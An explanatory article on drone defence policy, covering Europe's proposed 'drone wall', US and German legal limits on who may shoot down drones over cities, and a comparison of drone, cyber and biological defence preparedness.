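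Europe began to plan seriously for drone defence after about 20 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025. NATO fighters shot some of them down with missiles that cost far more than the drones. The European Commission then proposed a network of sensors and interceptors, which politicians called a "drone wall". It planned a first version by the end of 2026 and a complete one by the end of 2027. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, doubted that anyone could build it within three or four years. Governments also disagreed about how much control the Commission should have over defence, and countries far from Russia wanted protection too.

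### Who may shoot down a drone over a city?

The army can shoot down drones in wartime, but in peacetime American law limits who can stop a drone over a city. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so it is generally a crime to destroy one, and other laws restrict jamming. For years only a few federal departments were exempt. In December 2025 Congress extended the exemption to state and local police who complete federal training, partly because the football World Cup was coming to 11 American cities.

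That made it clearer who may act than who should decide. In February 2026 the US aviation authority suddenly closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, and reopened it within hours. News organisations reported that border officers had borrowed an anti-drone laser from the Pentagon and used it, including on a party balloon, before the aviation authority was satisfied that the laser was safe for airliners.

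Germany has a different difficulty, because its constitution limits what soldiers may do inside the country. In late 2025 its government approved bills to let federal police, and in some cases soldiers, use force against drones. But state police usually arrive first, and they may not have the equipment to stop a drone.

Even an officer with clear authority may have only a minute to decide. A drone that falls on a crowd can kill people even if it is unarmed, and so can stray bullets. Catching the drone in a net is safer but works only at short range. A city needs to decide beforehand which official gives the order, which methods are allowed above crowds, and who compensates people for damage.

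### How these defences differ from cyber defence

| | Cyber | Biological | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Hours to install a finished patch, but years to replace old systems | Weeks to confirm an outbreak, then months for a new vaccine | Minutes to respond, but years to expand missile production |
| Stockpiles | Backups and spare equipment | Masks, medicines and vaccines, many of which expire | Interceptors, which defenders can use only once |
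| Legal authority | The owner can usually disconnect its own system | Health officials can act in an outbreak, but few can compel suppliers to screen DNA | Depends on the place, the agency and whether the country is at war |
| Cost of a false alarm | An interrupted service | Delayed research, or closed schools and lost trust | A closed airport, or deaths from debris |

When threats change quickly, a government can prepare for long lead times by keeping enough supplies for the first weeks and paying factories to stay ready to switch to a new design. A large stockpile may be out of date by the time it is needed. Drone designs in Ukraine change within months, so this year's interceptors may be useless against next year's drones, and a vaccine made in advance may not match the disease that arrives. Masks and aircraft shelters go out of date much more slowly, so it makes sense to buy them early.

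False alarms are common in all three fields. When people in New Jersey reported unexplained drones in late 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 tips and found about 100 worth pursuing. Officials concluded that people had mostly seen ordinary aircraft, lawful drones and stars. An airport can reasonably stop flights for half an hour on such weak evidence, because it can start them again, but police need much better evidence before they fire at something above a crowded street.
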